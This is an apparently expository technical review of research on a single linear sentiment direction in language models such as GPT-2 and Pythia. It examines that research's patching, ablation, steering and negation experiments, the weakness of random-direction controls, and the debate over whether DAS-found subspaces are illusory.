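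For SST, Tigges and colleagues reduced the human labels to positive and negative and took phrases from the test set. They put each one in the frame "Review Text: … Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". They then matched phrases with the same number of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. The figures for the mean difference and PCA come from the preprint. The other figures are the same in both versions of the paper.

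| Direction | Toy reviews: shift | Toy reviews: flips | SST: shift | SST: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| 2-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the toy reviews, patching along any of the fitted directions moves the average answer well past the undecided point, so that the model favours the opposite answer. This is hard to explain as mere disruption of the model's processing, which would leave the model undecided, with a shift of around 50%. The result holds even for the directions found by 2-means and PCA, which use neither the sentiment labels nor the model's output.

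The 100% flip rate for DAS is limited evidence, because DAS was trained to maximise the effect of this kind of patch on prompts with the same template and answer words, so only the adjectives were new. The test was also small. All the toy flip rates are multiples of 1/22, which suggests 22 examples. With 22 successes out of 22, the true flip rate could still be about 87%, and the results for logistic regression and 2-means differ by only three examples.

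DAS beats the mean difference by a wide margin, but a fairly small change of direction could account for this. In the earlier simplified case, if the mean difference is 60° from the direction that later layers respond to, patching along the mean difference has an effect proportional to cos 60°, or 0.5. Patching along the direction halfway between them has an effect proportional to cos² 30°, or 0.75. The first effect is 67% of the second, the same as the measured ratio on the toy reviews (73.9 to 109.8). Tigges and colleagues' cosines put DAS about 30° from the mean difference in GPT-2 small and 31° in Pythia-2.8B. These angles come from other models, and from the first layer only, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that DAS works better because it is closer to the direction that later layers respond to. Researchers dispute whether a direction trained in this way can also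 mislead, by activating a route that the model does not normally use.

### How far the SST result goes

The DAS direction still flips 53.5% of the predictions on SST, even though the wording, frame and answer words differ from those in the toy reviews. Tigges and colleagues call this "a remarkable generalization result". The drop is much steeper for the other methods. The 2-means direction flips 72.7% of toy reviews but only 14.8% of SST pairs. Its shift of 22.1% on SST leaves more than half of the original logit difference in place.

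Patching the DAS direction on SST shifts the logit difference by 47.0%, which leaves its average close to zero, and flips about half of the predictions. The patch could produce these results by swapping the sentiment of the phrase in some pairs, or by erasing it and leaving the model to guess. Either way, the model's answer depends on this direction, since patching a random one does almost nothing. But only the toy reviews show clearly that putting in the opposite sentiment produces the opposite answer. The spread of shifts across individual SST pairs would help to separate the two explanations, because erasing would push the logit difference towards zero in most pairs, while swapping would fully reverse some pairs and fail to reverse others.

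Patching will probably miss some sentiment words, because two phrases with the same number of tokens may have them in different places. If the positive word is the third token of one phrase and the negative word is the seventh token of the other, patching at the third token brings in the activation of a neutral word. Tigges and colleagues matched the phrases' lengths to make such mismatches less likely, but this can't rule them out. The SST figures may therefore understate how much the model relies on the direction.

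The SST flip rates may also come from only about a third of the 460 pairs. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of flips out of 155 pairs, from 83 for DAS down to 1 for the random direction, and several are impossible with 460 pairs. If only 155 pairs were used, the DAS rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and the three simple methods between 14.8% and 17.4% are too close to rank.

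### Filtering and the choice of layer

Measuring the flip rate requires a filter like the one that removed the 17% of SST phrases that Pythia-1.4B misclassified, because if the model called both phrases in a pair positive, exchanging their sentiment perfectly would flip nothing. The filter doesn't obviously exaggerate the effect, since the phrases it removes probably include many borderline ones, which are the easiest to flip. Because of the filter, though, the results describe only how the model reaches its correct answers. They also aren't broken down by whether a phrase contains a negation, so they don't show whether patching works as well on "not good" as on "good".

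The choice of layer is more likely to have inflated the results. Tigges and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best one. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, and the highest of 24 noisy scores tends to be somewhat too high. In a test of this size, this could add a few points. It can't explain an effect of 50 points, particularly as the random direction scored under 1% in the same table. Choosing the layer on one set of phrases and reporting the result on another would be a cleaner test. Without that, the claim is that changing one component has this effect in at least one layer.

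A separate experiment compares patching at different layers in GPT-2 small and three Pythia models, and the revision adds Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B. It uses the same kind of SST text, but the prompt ends with "Overall the movie was very" and the score compares "good" with "bad", so the results aren't directly comparable to those in the table. In most cases, patching worked best near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues argue that a direction reflecting only the initial lookup would work best in the first or last layer. They speculate that models form abstract concepts in their middle layers.

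The peak in the middle could also have a more ordinary explanation. In the first layers, the vectors mostly reflect single words, which the model hasn't yet combined into the sentiment of the phrase. By the last layers, few components are left to respond to a changed activation. A patch in the middle is late enough to include the combined sentiment and early enough to affect later computation. This explanation weakens the argument for abstract concepts, but the peak is still evidence against the idea that the model looks up each word's sentiment and carries it unchanged to the end.

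The different kinds of evidence support each other only partly, because they come from different layers. Tigges and colleagues used first-layer directions to compare the fitting methods and label web text, but the strongest patching results come from directions fitted in later layers. The patching results show that the model uses a sentiment direction in the middle layers, but not that it uses the first-layer direction to the same extent.

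### Removing the direction from whole texts

Tigges and colleagues ablated the DAS direction in Pythia-2.8B at every token and in every layer. They fit a separate direction in each layer, so they probably removed a different direction from each one. Ablating in only one layer would be a weaker test, because later layers could write the same information back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for ablating a direction in all 80 layers of a model.

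The researchers used SST texts with at least one comma, because they later removed the direction at commas alone. They kept only texts that the model classified correctly, with its answer among its ten most likely next tokens, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction reduced accuracy to 62% and cut the logit difference by 71%. Doing the same with a small set of random directions changed both by less than 1%.

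The 76% in the abstract of Tigges and colleagues' 2023 preprint is those 38 points divided by the 50 points that the model had above chance. This calculation takes chance to be 50%, which is right only if the texts are about half positive and half negative.

The 71% is probably a plain reduction in the average logit difference, not a shift on the patching scale. A 71% shift on that scale would mean the average logit difference had changed sign, which is hard to reconcile with 62% of the answers still being correct. If it is a plain reduction, the model kept 29% of its original preference for the right answer.

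The revision repeats the test on longer texts. The researchers took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the DAS direction in the same way. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Chance is 50% because the classes are balanced, so the model lost 43 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 86%. With 2,000 reviews, 57% is still well above chance, so the model retained a little information about sentiment. The direction was found using a template of shorter text, so this result is some of the study's better evidence that the direction generalises.

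The model keeps some of its ability in both tests, possibly because the fitted direction is slightly off and ablation leaves part of the sentiment behind. The model may also represent some sentiment in other directions. Tigges and colleagues mention a third possibility, self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a component that researchers have disabled. Self-repair would make the direction look less important than it normally is.

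Starting from 100% accuracy can instead make the direction seem more important than it is, because a disturbance can only lower accuracy. The model will have got some of the retained texts right by only a small margin, and almost any large enough intervention would make it get a few of these wrong. A control should measure how much accuracy falls under a comparable but irrelevant intervention.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found a similar pattern in three newer language models. Removing a valence axis that had been found without sentiment labels lowered sentiment accuracy in all three, by as much as 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. The paper keeps its causal claim narrow, describing the result as evidence about a direction at the time the model runs, not as an intervention on a circuit.

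### Why a random direction is a weak control

The comparison with random directions is less decisive than it looks, because geometry almost guaranteed the outcome. The fall was 38 points for the sentiment direction and less than 1 point for random ones. Pythia-2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,560 of the variation in the activations, or about 0.04%. Replacing the component along it with an average therefore changes the vectors very little. A direction that explained just 1% of the variation would account for about 26 times as much as a random one.

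The same reasoning predicts that patching along a random direction has little effect. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. Patching along it therefore moves the activation only slightly, and later layers respond to only a small part of that movement. If the effect is proportional to the product of the two cosines, it is about 0.05% of the effect of a perfectly aligned direction. This alone is enough to explain why the measured shifts of 0.4% and 0.1% are small.

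In the self-published *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1*, Keloth (2026) reduced a sentiment vector to a few of its 768 coordinates and added it to the activations of OpenAI's original GPT from 2018. The reduced vector's effect, as a share of the full vector's effect, closely followed the cosine between the two vectors, with a correlation of 0.90 and a slope of 0.92. By that rule, a vector with a cosine of 0.02 would have about 2% of the effect.

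Removing a random direction as a control rules out some mistakes, such as an error in the activation-editing code that damages the model regardless of the direction. It doesn't rule out the more serious possibility that removing any direction along which the texts vary strongly, such as formality or topic, would also harm the model's answers.

Newer studies have tried to improve on this, with mixed success. *Nine Emotion Centroids* compares its valence axis with three random directions of equal length (norm) and finds that ablating these lowers accuracy by at most 0.88 points. Matching the length does not help much, because ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, which does not depend on the length of the vector used to mark that direction. The control is therefore about as weak as the one in the original study.

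*From Behavior to Mechanism* at least checks that its random ablation does something. The paper studies the model's tendency to derail in its replies. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other. The number of derailed replies fell only from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second, whereas removing the fitted direction reduced it to 9 and 5. The random ablation therefore affected the model's output, but a tiny change can alter one word of a long reply and everything after it, so different wording doesn't mean that the two interventions were of similar size.

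A better control matches the amount of activation removed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does this for emotion subspaces, which are sets of several directions. It compares each seven-dimensional emotion subspace with 50 random subspaces of the same dimension. Without using sentiment labels, it matches the interventions to a target energy, which is the squared length of what is removed by deleting a whole random subspace. The comparison then measures how much more accuracy the model loses when the removed material relates to emotion. Fifty controls also give a distribution, which a "small set" of random directions cannot. The tests match the size of the intervention but not the size of its effect on the output, which the paper notes as a remaining limitation.

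Another possible control is a direction fitted in the same way but not expected to affect behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction behind models giving in to pressure, and checks whether each fitted direction passes a validation test. It then also runs the ablation on a model whose direction failed. If behaviour changed there too, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some general way.

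A researcher could run an equivalent test for sentiment by training DAS on the same film reviews with shuffled labels, or by fitting a mean difference for something like tense or formality. They would check that removing the resulting direction takes out as much of the activations as removing the sentiment direction does, then remove it at every token and layer when the model processes the SST texts. The original finding would mostly hold if accuracy fell only to 90%, but not if it fell to 65%. The ablation results should also include tasks unrelated to sentiment, since removing a direction specific to sentiment should leave accuracy on those tasks nearly unchanged.

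The weak control mainly affects the ablation results, which show only a loss of accuracy, because many kinds of damage can cause that. It is less of a problem for the patching results. To reverse the model's answers on toy reviews, a direction has to carry the right information with the right sign, which a general disturbance would not do.

### Adding the direction while the model writes

Tigges and colleagues also tried activation addition, often called steering. This technique adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

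$$r \mapsto r + c\,d$$

The number $c$ is the steering coefficient. The experimenter can make it as large as they like, because steering, unlike patching, doesn't copy a value from a real text.

In a preprint, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a single prompt, in which someone says they loved a film and then starts to describe it with "the movie was just very...", and let the model continue. They added the sentiment direction in the first layer, multiplied by coefficients from 0 down to −20, and had GPT-4 label the sentiment of the continuations. The share of negative continuations rose gradually as the coefficient became more negative, and the text did not become completely incoherent. They described the output as extremely negative by a coefficient of −17.

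The researchers wrote that they were wary of pushing activations outside the range that the model normally produces, but that the smooth transition and the patching results together gave them "some confidence" that the effect was meaningful. Their caution was justified because the push was large. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the activations they plot for web text along the 2-means direction run from roughly −4 to a little over 2. If the steering direction had length one, a coefficient of −17 moved each token's activation by more than twice the width of that range. No ordinary text would put the model in such a state, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it handles a normal negative review.

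The experiment also used only one prompt, steered only from positive to negative, and reported no comparison with a random vector. That comparison would have been more useful here than for ablation, because adding 17 units along any direction changes the activations by the same amount. *Steering the Language Axis* scales its random vectors to match the size of the steering step, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses 50 random directions. If GPT-2 small's reviews turned negative only for the sentiment direction, the result would be much harder to dismiss as a side effect of extreme activations.

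## Deciding whether one direction is enough

The statement that a model represents sentiment along one direction combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that changing the activations along one direction is enough to change the model's answer. Directional patching on the toy reviews supports this claim, because patching along any of the fitted directions moved the average answer to the opposite sentiment.

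A stronger claim is that the direction holds all of the model's information about sentiment. Flipping the answer can't establish this. A model could store a word's sentiment twice, along two perpendicular directions, with later layers giving a weight of 0.6 to one copy and 0.4 to the other. Patching the first copy would then flip every answer, but the second would still hold the original sentiment. To support the stronger claim, researchers have to show that including the other directions changes little. Tigges and colleagues made two such comparisons, with different results. In a group of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small, patching along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of answers on the toy reviews, compared with 97% for patching all directions. At the commas in SST reviews, removing the direction from Pythia-2.8B lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the entire vector lowered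 it by 19.

The third claim is that the direction represents sentiment and nothing else. If so, neutral words should all have about the same sentiment activation, and removing the direction should leave unrelated tasks unaffected. But the activations of neutral words vary widely, as we would expect from superposition, so the claim is almost certainly false if taken strictly. A more useful question is how large this unrelated variation is compared with the difference in activation between "superb" and "dreadful", and whether it affects the output.

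### Giving DAS more dimensions

DAS can learn several directions at once, which allows a test of whether sentiment needs more than one. With $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_k$, the patch becomes:

$$a \mapsto a + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[(b-a)\cdot d_i\right]d_i$$

In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues trained DAS on the film adjectives, starting with one dimension and doubling the number each time. They then tested the result on short sentences about a character's mood, with varying adverbs. These were probably the same traveller sentences they used to test 2-means. More dimensions improved the score on the training texts but not on the mood sentences.

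Only the result on new texts is informative, because the improvement in training was almost guaranteed. A few dozen adjectives leave most of a 768-dimensional space unused, so DAS can always add a direction along which the training texts don't differ. Adding that direction leaves the training score unchanged, and DAS would choose a different one only if it raised the score.

For Pythia-1.4B, the researchers report results for up to three dimensions, using the best layer in each case:

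| Dimensions | Toy reviews: shift | Toy reviews: flips | SST: shift | SST: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |

On the toy reviews, the extra dimensions made practically no difference, since 95.5% is probably 21 of 22 examples. On SST, they reduced the effect. If the SST rates come from 155 pairs, as the percentages suggest, adding a second dimension reduced the number of flips by 7, which could easily be chance. Going from one dimension to three reduced it by 22, which is harder to attribute to chance.

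The fall on SST looks like overfitting. The second and third dimensions had no effect or helped slightly on film adjectives, but on real reviews they copy over whatever else differs between the two phrases. This shows that DAS could not find another useful dimension in texts that vary only in whether a film was good or bad, but it does not prove that sentiment has only one dimension.

One dimension may also not be enough on SST. Patching all 2,048 dimensions at every token would leave the model processing the partner text, so the shift would be about 100%. The effect must therefore rise again somewhere between 3 dimensions and 2,048. Patching the DAS direction gives 47.0%, so more than half of the full effect depends on the rest of the activation. A single direction could still account for the full effect if the one learned from toy reviews is at an angle to the one that matters for SST.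 Training DAS on some SST pairs and testing it on others would help to settle this. One dimension would be enough for film reviews if it then gave a shift close to 100%, but not if the shift on the held-out pairs kept rising as dimensions were added.

### A shared direction with narrower parts

Tigges and colleagues ask whether their direction is universal or only the main component shared by several directions, each used for a different sentiment task. As an invented example, suppose a model uses the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) for opinions about films and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for opinions about food. The two have a cosine of 0.64. The shared direction (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with both, so it would separate good from bad in either subject but miss the component specific to films or food.

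The dimension test can't rule out sentiment directions that differ partly by topic. DAS trained on films would find the film direction, which works less well on food. Extra dimensions wouldn't help, because the film texts contain no information about the food-specific part. Published results show a strong effect on the training template and a weaker one elsewhere, which more dimensions don't improve. This pattern fits partly topic-specific directions as well as it fits a single universal direction with some fitting error.

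Tigges and colleagues themselves suspect that the sentiment feature would split. They take the idea from 2023 work by Trenton Bricken and others on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. For sentiment, these might be, for example, praise for a performance, relief at good news and disgust at food.

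A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabelled directions, which researchers then have to interpret. Tigges and colleagues instead start with the concept of sentiment and look for its direction, which takes much less compute and needs only a toy dataset. But a method like the mean difference always yields exactly one direction, however many sentiment features the model has.

Newer work on larger models suggests that they have one dominant sentiment direction but also represent finer distinctions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotions varied most along valence, but the model still represents sadness and anger differently even though both are negative. Du and colleagues compared matched everyday events with good and bad outcomes. One direction fitted the average difference between the outcomes well but missed most of the difference in a typical pair, though not all of what it missed is finer-grained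 sentiment. These results support using one direction to summarise positive versus negative sentiment, but suggest that it doesn't fully describe what a model represents about feelings.

### One line with two ends, or two directions

A model could represent sentiment along a single direction with a positive end and a negative end. It could instead have one direction for positive words and another for negative words, and the fitted direction would be the difference between them. Tigges and colleagues argue that this distinction is not well defined, because they also found a direction that separates words that carry any sentiment from words that carry none.

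Call the valence direction $x$ and the sentiment direction $y$. Then a positive direction $p$ and a negative direction $n$ follow by addition and subtraction, and the same steps work in reverse:

$$p = x + y, \quad n = x - y \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad x = \frac{p+n}{2}, \quad y = \frac{p-n}{2}$$

Both pairs span the same plane, just as one can give a position on a map by north and east or by north-east and south-east. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and have length one, four words might have these invented readings:

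| Word | Valence ($x$) | Sentiment ($y$) | Positive ($p$) | Negative ($n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| dreadful | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| bittersweet | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns add no information, because each is the sum or difference of the first two. Both pairs describe the same residual stream equally well, but we can ask which combinations later components respond to. A model could contain both a neuron that fires only for negative words, which responds to something close to $n$, and a component that raises the logit of "great" and lowers that of "terrible" by the same amount, which responds to $y$.

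The table also shows that two directions hold more information than one. "Bittersweet" and "Tuesday" both have a sentiment of zero, and only valence distinguishes "bittersweet", which expresses mixed feelings, from "Tuesday", which expresses none. Whether one direction holds all the sentiment information therefore depends partly on whether that difference counts as sentiment.

The patching experiments could hardly have detected the valence direction $x$, because they pair positive words with negative words of similar valence. Swapping activations along $x$ therefore changes almost nothing, which is another reason a second DAS dimension didn't help. Pairing "superb" with a neutral adjective would vary valence as well as sentiment, and would show whether the model's confidence depends on valence.

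### How patching can create the effect it measures

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction learned by DAS can change the model's answer by a route the model does not normally use.

Patching along a direction can change the model's answer only if the two texts differ along that direction and it affects later layers. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. The texts may differ along a disconnected direction, which has no effect on later layers. A dormant direction would affect later layers but stays constant in normal use. A direction halfway between the two has both properties, because patching along it picks up the difference along the disconnected direction and writes some of it into the dormant one.

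Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The third number does all the work. The network ignores the first, and the second is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

| Patch | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
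| Third number only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch in the last row leaves the third number unchanged and sets the second to 2, a value it never takes in normal use. The output is still exactly the same as if the patch had replaced the number that actually carries the information.

Ablation would be misleading in the same way. If the average input is 3, setting the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ to its average in a run on 5 changes the hidden numbers from (5, 0, 5) to (4, −1, 5). The output becomes 3, the average, as though the network had lost its information about the input. But the third number is still 5, and the −1 that the ablation wrote into the dormant position cancels part of its effect on the output.

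Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. For a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off where John gives something to somebody, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. It relies on whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. The researchers nevertheless used DAS to look for a name-position direction among its 3,072 neurons, and also in the residual stream after the same layer. Their measure puts 100% at the point where the model is undecided, so the figures are twice the shift used for sentiment:

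| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the model. Removing those dimensions from the DAS direction in the MLP eliminated most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. For the DAS direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the relevant heads don't read made little difference.

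Two further results strengthen the objection. The researchers tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so success on new texts doesn't rule the problem out. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights can't have learned to represent the positions of names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who introduced DAS, also co-wrote the sentiment study, which had authors on both sides of this dispute.

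They mainly argue that activations normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful direction can include some of this variation. They demonstrate this on the copying network, where the obviously correct direction is that of the third number, (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part gives an output of 1.8, while patching along the full direction gives 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the correct direction would fail the same test that the MLP direction failed.

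This result depends on the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) being shorter than length one, which shrinks the patch. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling the vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make the loss larger. But the arithmetic gives the opposite result. With length one, the patch along the connected part yields 5, and the correct direction passes.

The test still fails on this network, but for a different reason. The network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way. With rescaling, the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating the hidden numbers would swap the roles of the two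 directions. They argue that the distinction becomes meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the GPT-2 evidence are more practical. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three such contributions together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way only has to produce one known answer, and many directions could do that.

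The two groups disagree less about where to use DAS. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment and got almost the same results. Patching changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because every update to a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

### Which sentiment results depend on DAS

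Tigges and colleagues fitted their DAS directions in the residual stream, training on dozens of adjectives and testing on new ones. They therefore avoided the worst conditions in this dispute, but some risk remains. On the toy reviews, the DAS patch shifted the answer by 109.8%, while swapping the words themselves would shift it by about 100%. Patching one component thus had a slightly larger effect than changing the text, which suggests that DAS somewhat exaggerates the direction's normal role.

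The mean difference, 2-means and PCA are a useful check because they don't use the model's output, so they can't be optimised to find a dormant direction. On the toy reviews, they still flip more than 70% of answers, so the claim that one direction is enough to change the output does not depend on DAS there. On SST, they flip only 12% to 17% of answers, compared with about half for DAS. This still confirms that the direction influences judgements of real reviews.

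The ablation results have no such backup, because the losses of accuracy on SST and IMDB, including the one from removing the direction only at commas, all came from DAS directions. In the copying network, ablating a misleading direction can look just like erasing the information. Repeating the SST and IMDB ablations with the mean difference would check for this and take little compute. A similar loss of accuracy would make a dormant route unlikely, while a much smaller one would not settle whether DAS had found a better direction or a misleading one.

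Makelov and colleagues also used checks that don't rely on the final answer. They computed the direction that the heads reading the name position are most sensitive to, and found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with their DAS direction in the residual stream. They also confirmed that the earlier heads known to supply this information write to the DAS direction. The equivalent check for sentiment would show that the components that process "superb" or "not good" write to the sentiment direction, and that the heads producing the verdict read from it.

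## Measuring what negation does to a word's sentiment

Words such as "superb" and "dreadful" have much the same sentiment wherever they appear, but the sentiment of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. This makes negation a useful test of the direction. If the sentiment activation at "good" stays positive in "not good", the direction represents only what the word usually means. If the activation turns negative, the model has combined the two words and represented the result along the same direction, even though none of the texts used to find that direction contained "not".

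Tigges and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by following the negated word through the layers. Let $r_\ell$ be the residual stream at that word after layer $\ell$, $d$ the sentiment direction and $\mu_\ell$ the average projection of ordinary words at that layer. The centred sentiment activation is:

$$s_\ell = r_\ell\cdot d-\mu_\ell$$

A negation flip is a change in the sign of $s_\ell$ between an early and a later layer. The early value mostly reflects the word itself, because few components have added information about its neighbours by then. For their layer-by-layer chart, the researchers fitted $d$ with 2-means after the first layer and used it at every layer, so changes in $s_\ell$ come from changes in the word's vector, not in $d$.

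### Three negated words

The example text is "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." The researchers coloured each word by its sentiment activation after the initial lookup and after each of the twelve layers. "Fail" and "doubt" are negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later. "Like" starts out positive and becomes negative. The chart has no numbers, so it shows the direction and rough timing of each change, but not its size.

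"Like" is the most informative of the three words. If sentiment activations tended to rise from layer to layer, "fail" and "doubt" would turn positive with or without the negation, but "like" would not turn negative. The text of the 2023 preprint gives a different third sentence, "I am not uncertain", in which "uncertain" also goes from negative to positive, and three words that all rise would be much weaker evidence. However, the preprint's chart shows "I don't like you", and the text of the 2024 revision matches the chart.

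The researchers entered the three sentences as one prompt, so the earlier sentences could have affected the sentiment measured at "like". They report that separate prompts gave an extremely similar pattern.

Newer work makes such an early change plausible. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with matched prompts without the negation. They read the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. Information about "not" therefore reaches the word early, although the model still has to compute the meaning of the combination.

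### The test on 27 texts

To measure the effect, Tigges and colleagues collected 27 short texts of the same kind and compared the negated word's sentiment activation at the 1st and 10th layers of GPT-2 small. The preprint reports the results as percentages for five fitting methods. The counts below are the only whole numbers out of 27 that match those percentages.

| Method | Texts that flipped | Flip rate | Median size of the flip |
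|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 26 | 96% | 107% |
| 2-means | 26 | 96% | 69% |
| Mean difference | 24 | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 21 | 78% | 44% |

The revision repeats the preprint's figures for logistic regression, DAS and 2-means but omits those for the mean difference and PCA, which had the lowest flip rates and the smallest flips. The remaining rates are all 96% or above, so the result seems to hardly depend on the method, whereas the rates in the preprint range from 78% to 100%.

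With so few texts, the rates are imprecise. Even if all 27 flip, the true rate could be about 90%, and if 21 flip, it could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The results for 2-means and the mean difference differ by only two texts. Still, most of the words flipped under every method, including the two that ignore the sentiment labels.

### What "size" means

The two versions describe the last column differently. The preprint describes it as the median size of the flip "centered around the mean activation", and the revision as the size relative to the size of the initial sentiment activation. Neither gives a formula. The column cannot be the change as a share of the initial value, which is the obvious reading of the revision.

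Suppose that "fail" has a centred sentiment activation of −2 at layer 1 and +0.9 at layer 10. There are at least three ways to express the size of this flip:

| Definition | Calculation | Result | Minimum for any flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change as a share of the initial value | 2.9 / 2 | 145% | 100% |
| Shift on the scale used for patching | 2.9 / 4 | 72.5% | 50% |
| Final value as a share of the initial value | 0.9 / 2 | 45% | 0% |

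The figures for all five methods fit the median final activation as a share of the initial one. They don't all fit the median change. Most words changed sign with every method, and a word has to move by more than its whole initial value to do that, so the median change would have to be above 100%, but only the DAS figure is. On the patching scale, where 50% means that the activation has reached zero, the median would have to be above 50%, but the figures for the mean difference and PCA are not.

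On that definition, a typical word that starts at −1 ends at about +0.69 with 2-means and +0.45 with the mean difference. This assumes that the researchers used the same zero point for both columns, the sign changes and the sizes. If they centred the activations for only one, the argument fails. The preprint links to the study's code, and checking the line that computes the size would settle the matter.

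Another puzzle is a reason to be cautious about the sizes. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the logistic regression direction is only 8° from the mean difference, yet its median flip is almost twice as large, at 86% compared with 45%. At that angle, the logistic regression direction is 0.99 of the mean difference plus 0.13 of a perpendicular direction. For such a small perpendicular part to explain the gap, negation would have to move a typical word along the perpendicular direction by about three times the word's initial sentiment activation.

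That is possible, because every layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors are usually much longer by layer 10. A small change in the direction can then bring a lot of unrelated information into the measurement. If so, the size of a flip partly depends on which of two nearly identical directions the researcher chose. The sign is more reliable, though it also changed for three texts.

### Would the words have flipped anyway?

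The test doesn't compare negated words with words that aren't negated. All three sentiment words in the example are negated, and the researchers report no results for sentences like "You always fail" or "I really like you".

This leaves open the possibility that later layers reverse the first-layer direction for every word, negated or not, which would also explain why "like" moves the opposite way. A word's sentiment may serve no further purpose once the model has passed it on, and a component could then cancel it, or overshoot and reverse it. In that case, "fail" would also turn positive in "You always fail". This explanation is not very likely, but the accuracy figures for held-out adjectives don't rule it out, because those figures use a new 2-means direction fitted at each layer. The preprint does compare "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate", but only to study a single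 neuron.

Centring can create or hide flips too. If a word's projection rises from −5 to −1 while the average for ordinary words stays at −3, the raw values never change sign, but the centred values flip from −2 to +2. If the average also rises, from −3 to −1, subtracting each layer's own average takes the word from −2 to 0, so it doesn't flip. Subtracting the first layer's average at both layers would still give −2 and +2, and would make many ordinary words appear to turn positive. The preprint mentions centring but does not specify whether each layer has its own average.

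A general rise in sentiment could flip only negative words, and a general fall only positive ones, so it would help to know how many of the 27 words start out positive. The preprint's appendix lists the words in its two main toy datasets but not these texts.

Tigges and colleagues also did not intervene on the flipped value. Their patching experiments show that the sentiment direction affects the model's answers, but the toy reviews contain no negations, and the SST results don't separate phrases with a negation from those without. The model could flip the sentiment activation at "good" without using the flipped value, and instead compute the sentence's sentiment from separate copies of "not" and "good" at the last token.

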